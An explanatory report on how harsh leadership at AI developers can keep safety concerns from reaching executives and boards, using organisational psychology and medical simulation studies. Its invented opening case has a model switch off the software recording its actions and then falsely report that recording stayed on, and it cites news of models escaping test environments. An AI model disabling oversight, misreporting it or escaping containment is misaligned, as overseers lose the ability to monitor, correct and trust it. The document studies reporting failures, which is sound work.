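# Abrasive leadership and the reporting of safety concerns inside AI companies

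## How a safety concern travels inside an AI company, and what counts as abrasive leadership

Abrasive leadership is a leader's repeated harsh treatment of staff, such as shouting, belittling, public blame or threats, whatever the leader intends. It affects safety at companies that train advanced general-purpose AI models because the people who build and test a model tend to learn of its dangers first, and they may not report them if they fear how their superiors will react. Almost no one has measured leaders' conduct and safety reporting together inside an AI company. Most of the evidence comes from other workplaces, such as hospitals, factories and offices, where researchers have studied harsh bosses and silent employees for decades.

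### A finding on its way up

In this invented case, a tester at an AI developer spends a Thursday evening checking how a new model, due for release the next Tuesday, handles long office tasks on its own. The tester reads the logs of forty runs and sees that in three of them the model switched off the software that records its actions, finished the task, and then said the recording had been on throughout. Nobody had asked the tester to look for this.

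The tester could choose not to report the result. It appeared in only three of forty runs and might come from a fault in the test setup. Everyone on the floor also remembers the spring launch, when the executive in charge of releases shouted at a manager in front of sixty colleagues for asking for another week. The tester does write to the team lead, but describes the problem as "odd logging behaviour, may be our setup".

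The team lead has a long list of open faults and reasonably asks for a way to reproduce this one, which takes Friday to produce. The safety team gets the note on Saturday. The model has passed all of the team's fixed tests that can block a release, but none of them covers the recording software. A proper rerun needs two days of computing time that another team has booked, so the safety team records the finding as "rare, unconfirmed" and schedules the work for after the launch. On Monday the executive reads a two-page release summary that covers the finding in half a line: "minor logging anomaly, follow-up planned". The release goes ahead. At its next quarterly meeting, the board learns that the model passed every required test.

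The report that reached the executive no longer described a model that had hidden its actions, although nobody in the chain had lied and the only person who ever shouted had done so months earlier. Some of the loss would have happened under even the kindest executive, because the team lead would still have wanted a reproduction and the computers would still have been busy. But the memory of the spring launch contributed to the tester's hedging, and perhaps to the safety team's mild label. Researchers studying abrasive leadership need to determine how much it contributed.

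Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that managers at each level have reasons to pass on good news, so bad news gets filtered out on the way up and senior management may receive only a small fraction of the information it needs. They propose a senior manager responsible for each risk, a chief risk officer who challenges that manager without making risk decisions, a quick way to alert senior staff when the level of risk changes, and a board committee that oversees senior management. The framework draws on finance, aviation and nuclear power. It does not measure how much bad news fails to reach senior management at AI developers.

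### Why AI developers depend on such reports

Staff often discover hazards by chance, whereas formal tests can check only for dangers that somebody has already thought of. Campos and colleagues give this as a reason why AI developers in particular need people who speak up. For example, an April 2025 update to ChatGPT made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and that its formal evaluations and a small user trial had both looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name the fault, but their remarks were the only warning that the review produced.

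When staff do not raise a concern, outsiders can seldom make up for it. Developers bring in external testers to red-team models (deliberately try to make them misbehave) and to measure what the models can do. But in choosing safeguards, a developer also decides how much risk to accept, and Campos and colleagues note that most third parties cannot tell from the outside how much that is. Outsiders have even less access to unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that staff at the two companies worry about unreleased systems.

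Release schedules also affect how a safety concern is received. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had e-mailed top executives a warning about security, months before the company's models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations. The version in Business Standard (2026) reports that the e-mails expressed concern that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the Straits Times version, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), executives told the two that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the issues people report. The allegation is about haste, and a concern raised four days before a launch would face the same time pressure whether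 the executive was gentle or harsh.

### The terms

**Incivility** is mildly rude behaviour at work that may or may not be meant to harm, such as interrupting a colleague or leaving a message unanswered. Andersson and Pearson (1999) introduced the concept in *Tit for tat?* and argued that small slights can spiral into open aggression. If a team lead ignores the tester's note twice, the tester cannot tell whether the lead is being rude or is just busy.

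**Abusive supervision** is more serious. The management scholar Bennett Tepper introduced the term in 2000 for subordinates' perception that a supervisor is persistently hostile towards them, verbally or nonverbally, but not through physical contact. A single outburst does not qualify. *Linking Abusive Supervision to Promotive and Prohibitive Voice Behavior* notes, in describing Tepper's concept, that the supervisor does not have to mean harm. *Beyond Mistreatment at the Relationship Level* adds that some supervisors may mistreat people to get better work out of them. Because the term refers to a perception, two people under the same manager can report different amounts of abusive supervision.

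**Abrasive leadership** is a term from coaching practice. Laura Crawshaw, a former psychotherapist who coaches executives, developed the idea in a 2005 dissertation and a 2007 book, as Crawshaw recounts in *On Coaching Abrasive Leaders*. In an interview for HigherEdJobs' *Addressing Abrasive Leadership on Your Team*, Crawshaw applied the word to any conduct that causes enough distress to disrupt an organisation, including sexual harassment, and did not distinguish between abrasive, abusive and bullying leaders. Crawshaw chose the word partly because employers who deny having bullies will readily admit to having abrasive leaders. This broad meaning is awkward for research because it groups together acts with different causes and different legal consequences. The narrower meaning of repeated harsh treatment keeps what matters for safety reporting and stays close to the behaviours that the Institute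 of Coaching's *Coaching Abrasive Leaders* lists as typical: over-control, overreaction, threats, public humiliation and condescension. Most of the figures on harsh leaders concern Tepper's concept, abusive supervision, because it came with a questionnaire.

*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defines **psychological safety** as a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error or disagreeing. The paper distinguishes this belief from permissiveness and from cohesiveness, which can make people less willing to challenge each other. Psychological safety can differ between teams in the same company, so the tester's colleagues may feel free to speak while members of the safety team do not.

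**Voice** is telling someone at work about a concern or idea when one could have kept quiet. Elizabeth Morrison's definition, which most researchers follow and *Investigating voice in action teams* quotes in full, adds that the communication is informal and that the speaker hopes to bring about an improvement. **Silence** is knowingly withholding a concern or idea that could matter. *Reading the Wind* explains that this differs from a low rate of voice, because some people say nothing only because they have nothing to report, such as a tester who never opened the logs. Silence is hard to count because no report arrives in either case.

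**Escalation** is passing a safety concern up to someone with the authority to act on it. **Whistleblowing** is reporting wrongdoing or danger through a special channel inside or outside the organisation, such as an anonymous hotline or a regulator. Janet Near and Marcia Miceli's classic 1985 definition covers illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices. For AI, the definition also needs to include danger, because a model that hides its actions may put people at risk even if no one has broken a rule. **Retaliation** is punishing someone for raising a concern, for example by dismissing, demoting or excluding them.

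### Harsh manner, high standards, dishonesty and retaliation

Complaints about a difficult boss often run these four together. They call for different proof and different cures.

A harsh manner is about how a leader speaks to people. Suppose the executive shouts at the tester for bringing bad news, and then holds the release. The decision is good even though the executive treated the tester badly. The people in the room saw what happened, so the obvious steps are to survey or interview them, and then to coach or replace the leader.

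Now suppose the executive says calmly that three runs prove little, and asks for two hundred more by morning with a written account. This is a high standard, and the tester may have a miserable night, but they have every reason to report the next finding. Edmondson quotes two nurses from different teams in the same hospital. One said that mistakes with toxic drugs are serious, "so you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". The other said, "You get put on trial!" Both teams took errors seriously, but only the second nurse expected blame. *Debunking misconceptions about workplace psychological safety*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, summarises a 2025 article in which Edmondson and Michaela Kerrissey repeat that psychological safety does not mean being nice, and that leaders can still hold people to account for their performance.

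A leader's high standards help a safety concern advance if the leader demands better evidence, but hinder it if the leader demands that nothing delay the launch. In *Harmful Leader Behaviors*, Almeida, Den Hartog and colleagues (2021) built a questionnaire that scores intimidation separately from excessive pressure for results, which they define as pursuing the team's goals regardless of the harm to its members. A polite leader can still score high on pressure, and coaching that leader in courtesy would not change the deadline.

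Dishonesty can also be courteous. An executive who knows of the three runs but pleasantly tells the board that testing found nothing has misled the people responsible for oversight. Staff opinion is weak evidence of such dishonesty. It is better judged by comparing what the executive had read with what they told the board, and the remedy is a route to the board that bypasses the executive. Research blurs the distinction between dishonesty and harshness, because Tepper's questionnaire includes an item on breaking promises alongside items on ridicule and public put-downs, as QIC-WD's *Abusive Supervision* shows. A high score may therefore partly reflect dishonesty.

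A month after the launch, the executive might thank the tester warmly and move them to a project with no access to new models. Showing that this was retaliation would require the dates, the stated reasons, and what happened to comparable colleagues who had kept quiet. Employers will usually have another explanation, and sometimes it will be correct. Legal protection and an independent appeal address retaliation in a way that better manners cannot. According to Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting*, when organisations punish internal reports, the bad practice typically grows worse until someone goes to the press or a government agency.

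One act can fall under two of these headings. An executive who shouts that anyone who delays the launch will be fired is being harsh and also threatening retaliation. If staff then stop speaking up, it is hard to tell whether the shouting or the threat caused it.

### The claim in three links

The claim that abrasive leadership endangers AI safety breaks down into three steps:

1. A leader's conduct changes what staff expect to happen if they report a concern.
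2. That expectation changes whether they report it, how soon, and how plainly.
3. The report changes a decision, for example by delaying a release or adding a safeguard.

A leader's conduct can shape the expectations of people it wasn't directed at. The tester was never shouted at, but hedged because of what had happened to somebody else. Expectations also have other sources, and people can fear losing influence by speaking out even under a perfectly civil leader. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a study by the company Gladstone AI for the US State Department. Gladstone AI spoke to more than 200 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Many of those who shared worries in private thought they would probably lose their influence over later decisions if they went public.

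Edmondson proposed that people reveal errors when they believe their team will not reject them for it and can use the information. In a study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, teams with more psychological safety showed more learning behaviour, such as asking for help and discussing errors. Confidence in the team's abilities was not associated with learning behaviour once Edmondson had controlled for psychological safety. This suggests that fear of rejection is a bigger obstacle to speaking up than doubt that the team can act. However, the result is a correlation from one manufacturer, and the study measured everyday learning, not attempts to stop a product launch.

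The step from voicing a concern to making a decision about it gets the least attention and may be the weakest. In the sycophancy case, testers voiced unease, but OpenAI weighed it against good test scores and favourable user reactions, launched the update, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". Nothing in the company's account suggests that anyone was harsh. In health care, too, official inquiries have found that organisations frequently fail to act on concerns raised by staff until a disaster happens, according to *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare*.

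When executives rarely act on safety reports, losing some of those reports does less harm. Suppose 100 testers each find a real hazard, and 90 report it under a civil leader but only 60 under an abrasive one. If executives change course on one report in three, the civil leader's company corrects 30 decisions and the abrasive leader's company corrects 20. If they change course on one report in thirty, the companies correct three and two. The 30 missing reports therefore mean ten fewer corrected decisions in the first case and one fewer in the second. In the second case, teaching executives to listen would do far more good than teaching them to be polite.

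Deadline pressure could also explain any link between harsh leaders and quiet staff. A looming release can make an executive short-tempered and leave a tester no time to write up a finding, so harshness and silence would rise and fall together without one causing the other. Researchers can test whether harshness itself causes silence with an experiment that varies the leader's behaviour and holds the deadline fixed, but not with a survey taken at a single moment.

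## Theories of why people keep bad news from a harsh leader

Long before anyone surveyed staff about harsh bosses, psychologists had shown that people hold back bad news. Some theories explain this mainly by the leader's conduct, while others predict that staff would stay quiet under almost any leader. An AI developer that replaces a harsh executive will hear more bad news only if the executive's conduct was keeping people quiet.

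### Reluctance that needs no harsh leader

In 1970 Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named the MUM effect, short for "keeping mum about undesirable messages". *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes the experiment. While each of 36 participants worked on a dummy task, an experimenter came in to say that an absent participant should phone home for some good news or some bad news. The experimenters left, and an actor playing the absent participant walked in. All but one of the 36 said that there was a message. 82% also said so when the news was good, but only 26% did when it was bad, even though the actor asked whether they knew anything more about the call.

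Two years later Tesser, Rosen and a colleague found that the reluctance depended on who was listening. Of the participants who met an uninvolved third person, 85% said what kind of news had come. Of those who met the intended recipient, everyone with good news passed it on, but only half of those with bad news did. If the same thing happens in companies, a worrying test result could be widely known among staff and still not reach the executive whose launch it threatens.

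Researchers disagree about why people withhold bad news. Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, sets out two explanations. Messengers may want to avoid looking bad to the recipient, or they may want to avoid the discomfort of upsetting someone. A harsh leader should hear much less bad news than a gentle one if messengers are protecting themselves, but staff may withhold as much from a popular executive as from a feared one if they want to avoid upsetting the recipient.

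Earlier studies mostly favoured self-protection as the explanation, although most of them had strangers deliver the news. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, found the opposite among 309 students who imagined knowing a close friend's exam result. On a seven-point scale, their reluctance to share it averaged 5.4 when the friend had failed and 2.3 when the friend had passed. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance strongly, fear of blame predicted it weakly, and fear of being thought badly of did not reliably predict it. But a friend cannot fire the messenger, so the result is a poor guide to how much people's fear for themselves matters at work. It does suggest some reluctance would remain without that fear.

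An older field experiment also suggests that people hold back bad news even when they have little reason to fear the recipient. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes how researchers left postcards on public transport in five European cities, as if they had been lost. Finders, who had never met the recipients, sent on more of the cards with good news than with bad, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid.

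People do pass on bad news in some conditions. Weenig, Groenenboom and Wilke (2001) point out in *Bad News Transmission as a Function of the Definitiveness of Consequences* that research on rumours sometimes finds less reluctance to do so. A clear duty to report may also help. Head and colleagues had students play middle managers with orders to relay budget decisions to their subordinates. The researchers expected them to use memos to avoid announcing a failed request in person, but the students delivered bad news face to face more often than by memo or telephone. The students had to deliver the news and were speaking to people below them, so the experiment is only weak evidence that making reporting part of someone's job would get more bad news to the top.

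### Fear and futility

Messengers have some reason to worry about how others will see them. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) found in eleven experiments that people dislike innocent bearers of bad news, even when the news is the outcome of a random draw. The dislike was stronger when the news was unexpected and weaker when recipients knew that the messenger meant well. A safety tester who interrupts a confident launch with an unexpected problem therefore risks being disliked even by a fair-minded executive.

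At work, people also fear punishment, which need not be formal. *'Be a Model, Not a Critic'* cites interviews by Milliken and colleagues from 2003 in which employees worried about being seen as a "trouble maker" or becoming an outcast. Staff who kept quiet could expect kinder labels, such as "fitting in". An abrasive leader adds to this fear, even among staff who are never the target. On this theory, staff whose careers the leader controls should be the least likely to speak up.

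Others stay silent because they think speaking up is futile. They may have reported something before, received polite thanks and seen nothing change. Fear and futility look the same from the outside, since no report arrives in either case. Frightened staff would probably use an anonymous hotline if they trusted the anonymity, but staff who think nobody will act on a report have no more reason to use a hotline than to tell their manager.

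*Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) found that perceived impact, the belief that speaking makes a difference, was more strongly related to how much people spoke up, while psychological safety was more strongly related to how much they withheld. According to Psych Safety's digest of the paper, the result comes from a meta-analysis of 162 papers and a study that followed the same people for six months and tested for reverse causation.

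On this view, voice and silence are separate behaviours, and someone can do a lot of both. An engineer may send the executive ten suggestions a month for improving a model and still withhold the one finding that would delay its release. Counting only the suggestions would make the company's culture look open. According to Psych Safety's summary of a 2023 review by Elizabeth Morrison, people who warn of problems become more anxious, while people who suggest improvements feel proud.

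A harsh leader can make people both afraid to speak up and doubtful that it would help. An executive who shouts at a manager for requesting another week makes such requests look dangerous and unlikely to succeed. SIOP, the professional society for industrial and organisational psychologists, cites research that links supervisors' hostility to a weaker climate for speaking up and to employees speaking up less afterwards. Fear, a sense of futility or both could explain that pattern.

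### The decision in numbers

A simple inequality separates the two. Let p be the chance that speaking changes the decision, B the benefit if it does, q the chance of a penalty for speaking and L the size of that penalty. A person speaks if

p × B > q × L

B and L measure, in the same units, how much the speaker cares about each outcome. This matters because most of the benefit of a safety report goes to other people, while the speaker bears the penalty. The values below are illustrative.

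| Situation | p | B | q | L | p × B | q × L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | 10 | 3 | 2 | Speaks |
| Penalty more likely | 0.3 | 10 | 0.4 | 10 | 3 | 4 | Silent |
| Speaking less likely to work | 0.15 | 10 | 0.2 | 10 | 1.5 | 2 | Silent |
| Penalty more likely, strong moral conviction | 0.3 | 20 | 0.4 | 10 | 6 | 4 | Speaks |
| Penalty more likely, good job offers elsewhere | 0.3 | 10 | 0.4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | Speaks |
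| Unvested equity at risk | 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | 20 | 3 | 4 | Silent |

Either doubling the chance of a penalty or halving the chance of changing the decision is enough to silence the person. If the company then introduces protection against retaliation that lowers the chance of a penalty, q, to 0.2, the frightened person speaks again. The person who thinks speaking is futile stays silent, because their q was already 0.2. That person needs evidence that reports alter decisions, such as a published list of releases that the company delayed after a concern.

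In theory, a company could still get the second person to speak by making them unusually safe. At a q of 0.1, the expected penalty is 1 and the expected benefit is 1.5. But writing up a finding also takes time. If that time counts as a loss of 1, someone who sees only a 5% chance of changing the decision will stay quiet even with no risk of a penalty, because the expected benefit is just 0.5. *Why People Don’t Always Speak Up At Work* quotes the researchers behind the 2021 study as suggesting that organisations may need "a voice system and a silence system", each with its own practices.

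The last three rows of the table show factors that can outweigh a leader's manner. Moral conviction raises B. A tester who believes that a model could seriously hurt people may speak up despite a 40% chance of a penalty, while a colleague who sees only a software fault would stay silent at the same risk. Anger can also lead people to speak up by making them care less about the penalty. A harsh leader might then provoke reports that fear would otherwise suppress, although an angry employee may complain about the leader and never mention the model.

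A sense of duty does not easily overcome reluctance to share bad news. In Dibble's exam experiment, whether the news was good or bad accounted for 53% of the variation in students' reluctance to tell their friend, while how obliged they felt to tell accounted for about 4%. However, the students faced an awkward conversation, not a danger to the public.

High demand for AI staff reduces how much a researcher loses by being dismissed, since they may find a comparable job within weeks. Unvested equity, meaning shares that employees receive only if they stay for a set time, increases the loss. At a fast-growing developer, these shares may be worth far more than the salary, and equity terms became a public dispute at OpenAI in 2024. A researcher who could easily find another job may still lose a lot of money by being dismissed, so neither fact alone predicts whether they will speak. A study that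 compared silence at AI developers and hospitals without asking about equity and job offers could easily attribute their effects to the leaders.

### Silence without a calculation

People do not work through an inequality every time they notice a problem. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, proposed that they often follow rules they take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. In interviews at a large corporation, the researchers found such rules behind people's reluctance to offer even suggestions meant to help the company. Three further studies followed, including a survey of whether the rules were common elsewhere. *From the pages' Implicit voice theories* (2012), a reader's summary on a blog, lists five:

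- The boss identifies with the current way of doing things and will take criticism of it personally.
- One needs solid data or a solution before speaking.
- One should not go over the boss's head.
- One should not embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up damages one's career.

These beliefs helped explain some of the silence that other known causes could not. They need not feel like fear. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes the paper as finding that sometimes "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place". An employee with such a belief might sincerely say in a survey that they are not afraid of their manager.

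The demand for solid data is a particular problem in AI safety, where the first sign of a danger may be a few odd results that nobody can yet reproduce. The invented tester who wrote "may be our setup" may have been following this rule as much as remembering the executive's outburst. A scientist would call the same caution good practice, so it is hard to distinguish from self-censorship.

In *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, Glassenberg (2012) describes the rules as something employees have internalised from dealing with authority over time. If so, staff may stay silent under a considerate executive because of a harsh one at a previous company, and reporting should recover only slowly after an abrasive leader is replaced. The present leader may also not be to blame for all of a team's silence. To separate that leader's effect from the effect of earlier experience, researchers would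 need to know what staff believed before they joined.

Rudeness may also distract people so that they miss problems, rather than choose not to report them. A person who has just been humiliated may keep going over the incident and have less concentration left for their work. Psychologists have tested this idea by having someone be rude to people before a task. The theory predicts that a tester will overlook strange test runs even if the rude person has no power over them and will never read the report. Protection against retaliation cannot help, because the tester has noticed nothing to report. A company could check whether distraction or fear is the cause by planting known faults in test material. Distracted staff will find fewer of the faults, whereas frightened staff will find them but leave them out of their reports.

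### Leaving instead of speaking

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1970) distinguished two ways to respond to an unsatisfactory firm, organisation or country. People can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty can lead people to choose voice over exit. Writing about American society, Hirschman asked why anyone would speak up and get into trouble when they could simply leave.

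Outside job offers make it easier for a safety researcher to speak up, because dismissal would hurt less, but they also make it easier to leave without saying anything. Hirschman thought that voice, his term for complaining to bring about change, weakens most when a firm's most quality-conscious customers or an organisation's most valuable members leave. An AI developer whose most worried testers resign will hear fewer concerns, and may take the quiet as a sign that things have improved. Unvested equity discourages people from leaving, but it also gives them more to lose by speaking up.

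Loyalty does not reliably produce early warnings either. Hirschman argued that people who gave up a lot to join something are slow to admit misgivings about it, but press for change with unusual force once they do. He had emigrants to the United States in mind. Researchers who turned down other careers to work on what they consider the most important technology of their time may well behave the same way. If so, a company full of them would hear few mild concerns and occasionally face open revolt.

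The scheme has been hard to test. Dowding et al. (2000), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, reviewed three decades of work that used it and called the results "somewhat disappointing" given how perceptive the original idea was. They thought researchers would have to separate different kinds of exit, voice and loyalty before they could derive testable predictions. For AI developers, it would help to record whether people who left had raised a concern first, and whether they went to a competitor, a regulator or the press.

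### Three ways to treat a messenger

Ron Westrum, who studied safety in fields such as aviation and health care, sorted organisations into three types by how information flows through them. *Westrum’s Organisational Cultural Typologies* describes how each type treats messengers. A pathological organisation is oriented towards power, and its messengers are "shot". A bureaucratic organisation is oriented towards rules and neglects its messengers. A generative organisation is oriented towards performance and trains people to bring news.

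The types fit the inequality well. Shooting messengers raises q, neglecting them lowers p, and training them should improve both. A company with no abrasive leaders can therefore still lose safety concerns by filing them away. In the invented case, the executive's outburst in spring was pathological, but the safety team's label of "rare, unconfirmed" and the two-day wait for computers were bureaucratic. Coaching the executive would have dealt only with the outburst.

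In a talk published by IT Revolution, which produces books and conferences for technology managers, Westrum said that the flow of information reflects how managers shape values and behaviour. DORA's *Generative organizational culture*, a guide from a research programme on software teams, cites Westrum's view that good information answers the receiver's questions, arrives in time and comes in a form the receiver can use. The half-line about a "minor logging anomaly" arrived before the release, but it did not answer the receiver's questions or come in a form the receiver could use.

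The typology is more useful for describing companies than for explaining why their employees withhold bad news. If researchers call a company pathological because it punishes messengers, they cannot then use that label to explain why its messengers stay silent. They would have to measure the leaders' priorities separately and check whether these predict what employees report. Most of the support for the typology comes from case studies, and a single company may contain all three types in different parts of the organization.

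### What happens along the chain

After somebody voices a concern, it must still be passed on at each handover. The invented finding had to go through four handovers, from tester to team lead, to safety team, to executive, to board. If a concern has a 95% chance of being passed on at each handover, the board hears of 0.95⁴, or 81%, of concerns. If the chance is 75%, the board hears of only 32%. Nobody needs to be especially timid for this to happen, since each person still passes on three concerns out of four.

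If staff also have a direct channel to the board and use it for 20% of concerns, whatever happens in the chain, the board misses a concern only when both routes fail. In the company with 75% handovers, the share of concerns reaching the board rises from 32% to 1 − (0.684 × 0.8), or 45%. In the company with 95% handovers, it rises only from 81% to 85%. A direct channel therefore helps more when the chain is less reliable, provided that staff there use it.

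The assumption that the two routes are independent matters here. If fear of the same executive keeps people from using either route, the direct channel may carry only concerns that would have arrived anyway, leaving the share of concerns delivered at 32%. If people use the direct channel precisely when the chain has failed, the share reaches 52%. If staff believe the executive can trace reports made through the direct channel, the share will be little higher than 32%, however many reports the channel receives.

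The outcomes of the handovers are also linked, because everyone along the chain may be reacting to the same leader. Suppose half of all concerns are routine and have a 90% chance of being passed on at each handover, while the other half threaten a launch and have a 60% chance. The average is still 75%, and the board now hears of 39% of concerns overall, which looks better than 32%. But it hears of 66% of the routine ones and only 13% of those that threaten a launch. Even these figures overstate what the board learns, since a concern counts as delivered when it arrives as half a line in a summary.

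## Experiments that varied how a leader or expert behaved

Researchers can separate the effect of a leader's manner from that of deadline pressure by randomly assigning people to a harsh or a civil leader and giving everyone the same task. Any difference in behaviour then comes from the leader's conduct or from chance, and researchers can calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. Most of these experiments have used simulated medical emergencies or university students. A few measured whether people challenged a superior who was making a mistake. Most measured how well people worked just after someone was rude to them, which is less closely related to safety reporting.

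### Challenging a senior doctor

Barzallo Salazar and colleagues, in *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014), ran the experiment closest to the situation of a tester with bad news. They taught 55 medical students to burn tissue before cutting it on a simulator for keyhole surgery. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon encouraged some students, chosen at random, with lines such as "Your opinion is important," and told the rest things like "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." The operation was otherwise identical. At one point the surgeon wrongly told the student to cut without burning first.

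Of the 28 encouraged students, 23 (82%) questioned the order and did not cut, compared with 8 of the 27 discouraged students (30%). With so few students, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 75 percentage points, rather than the 52 observed, but even 30 would be a large effect for a few sentences from a surgeon.

The trial had no neutral group, so it cannot show how much of the gap came from discouragement and how much from encouragement. The researchers concluded that a discouraging environment makes trainees speak up less. But if 75% of students would have challenged a surgeon who neither encouraged nor discouraged them, discouragement caused most of the gap, and if only 35% would have, encouragement did. If discouragement matters more, an employer could restore most of the lost reports by removing a harsh executive. If encouragement matters more, a merely polite successor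 would change little, because staff would stay quiet until someone actively invited them to speak.

*The effect of stress on learning in surgical skill acquisition* shows that the speaking-up trial could be repeated, using an existing method, with the comparison it lacked: a surgeon who only watches. In that 2016 experiment, 40 medical students practised a cutting task alone, or while an expert surgeon watched, encouraged or criticised them.

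The discouraging script also changed both the surgeon's manner and what the surgeon told students to do. A surgeon could say "Save questions for next time" in a friendly voice. Some students may have cut because they were intimidated, and others because they had been told this was not the time for questions.

*Power and conflict* (Friedman and colleagues, 2015) varied a superior's manner more broadly and found no clear effect. The researchers put 34 trainees through a simulated airway emergency with an actor playing a consultant anaesthetist, the most senior grade. The consultant was either strict and excluding or open and inclusive, and made clearly wrong decisions that gave each trainee four chances to object. The researchers scored how effectively the trainees challenged the consultant. The median of the trainees' best scores was 3.0 with the strict consultant and 3.5 with the open one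 (p = 0.06, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05).

This is weak evidence that manner makes no difference. If the trainees were split evenly, each group had 17 people, and a trial of that size can reliably detect only effects of about one standard deviation or more. The difference was also in the expected direction. The trial does show that trainees challenged the consultant poorly in both groups, including when the consultant was approachable.

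An earlier simulation supports the same conclusion. PSNet's *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (2013) summarises work by Sydor and colleagues in which a supervisor ordered anaesthesia trainees to give blood to a patient who had refused transfusions on religious grounds. Most trainees complied, and most did not question the order even when the researchers had set up a team without a hierarchy.

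The surgeon in the 2014 trial got 82% of students to object, while the open consultant did only a little better than the strict one. Two differences between the trials may explain this. The students had just learned a simple rule and only had to notice the surgeon breaking it, whereas the anaesthesia trainees had to judge a crisis as it unfolded. The anaesthesia researchers also graded how well trainees objected, while the surgical researchers counted only whether students objected. A leader's invitation may therefore work best when the junior person is sure of the facts, which a tester who has seen three odd runs out of forty seldom is.

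### An insult from a visiting expert

The best-known experiment on rudeness and safety varied the behavior of an outside expert, not a leader. For *The Impact of Rudeness on Medical Team Performance* (2015), Riskin, Erez and colleagues recruited 72 staff from neonatal intensive care units at four Israeli hospitals and formed 24 teams of one doctor and two nurses. They told the teams that a visiting head of an American intensive care unit would watch them by webcam. The visitor was an actor, and the comments the teams heard by telephone were recordings.

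The researchers randomly assigned 13 teams to hear rude comments and 11 to hear neutral ones. Before the exercise, the rude visitor said he was "not impressed with the quality of medicine in Israel". Ten minutes in, he added that medical staff like those he had observed in the country "wouldn't last a week" in his department, and that he hoped not to fall ill while in Israel. The researchers wrote the script so that he never criticised the team's own work. This separates the effect of rudeness from that of feedback, since a team told it had made a mistake might do worse for other reasons.

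The patient was a mannequin of a premature baby with a fast-moving bowel disease. Later in the exercise, fluid from a leaking line began to press on the baby's heart. Three experienced clinicians, who did not know which teams had heard the insults, watched the videos and rated each participant from 1 (failed) to 5 (excellent). Staff who had heard the insults averaged 2.6 for diagnosis, compared with 3.2 for the others, and 2.8 for procedures such as resuscitation, compared with 3.3.

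Both groups recognised the baby's breathing trouble about equally well (3.2 against 3.4), but the insulted group scored lower on spotting the fluid around the heart (2.2 against 3.2). The heart problem came after the second insult, so the larger gap may reflect more rudeness rather than a particular effect on detecting subtle or unexpected problems, which is what a safety tester does.

To examine how the insults worsened performance, the researchers used the judges' ratings of teamwork in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Staff who had heard the insults scored 0.51 lower on sharing information, and each extra point of sharing went with a diagnostic score 0.47 higher. Multiplying the two gives 0.24, a little under half of the 0.53-point gap in diagnosis. For procedures, the intermediate step was asking for help. The insults lowered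 it by 0.38, and each extra point went with a procedural score 0.41 higher. The product, 0.16, is about a third of the gap in procedural scores.

The findings on information sharing are the most relevant part of the trial, because a concern that goes unreported in a company is also information that one person has and a colleague needs. They are also the least certain. The researchers randomised the insults but could not randomise how much people shared. Judges rated sharing and help-seeking with a single question each. The same judges also rated performance from the same videos, so a judge who thought that a nurse was doing badly might have marked everything down.

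The main result also has a weakness, because the simple comparison of scores treated the 72 participants as independent even though teammates heard the same recording and worked on the same baby. If teammates' scores were correlated at 0.5, the 72 participants would provide only as much information as 36 independent ones, and the difference in diagnosis would be of borderline statistical significance. The mediation analysis did account for teams, and its estimates were still statistically distinguishable from zero, though only narrowly. The Bottom Line's *The Impact of Rudeness on Medical Team Performance*, an appraisal for critical care doctors, praises the blinding but notes that nobody knows whether a drop of this size would matter to a real patient.

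### How 12% turned into "more than 50 percent"

Scores fell by 17% for diagnosis and 15% for procedures, but press accounts made the effect look several times larger. A 2016 post on Psychology of Medicine put the fall in performance at "more than 50 percent".

The larger figure seems to come from mistaking a share of variance for a percentage fall in performance. Variance measures how much people's scores differ from each other, whether because of rudeness, skill, experience, fatigue or something else. Rudeness alone accounted for 10.0% of the variance in diagnosis and 11.2% in procedures, or about 12% when the researchers analysed both together. A fuller model that also included how much each person had shared information and sought help accounted for 52% and 43% respectively. Most of the extra 40 points or so in diagnosis is not an effect of rudeness, because good teams share information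 whether or not anyone insults them.

The journalists' mistake appears in the paper itself. The results section gives the figures for rudeness alone, but the discussion section attributes 52% and 43% to rudeness and compares these with 23% for the effect of chronic sleep loss on doctors' performance. Two years later, Medical Xpress (2017) quoted Amir Erez, one of the researchers, as saying that rudeness accounted for more than 40% of the variance in practitioners' performance, and poor judgment from lack of sleep for 10 to 20%. The World Economic Forum (2017) published the same comparison. With the correct figure for rudeness, sleep loss matters about twice as much as rudeness, which reverses the paper's ranking. Harding (2015), in *Rude Comments Damage Medical Team Performance*, had reported the scores and the 12% correctly for Reuters Health within days of the paper's publication.

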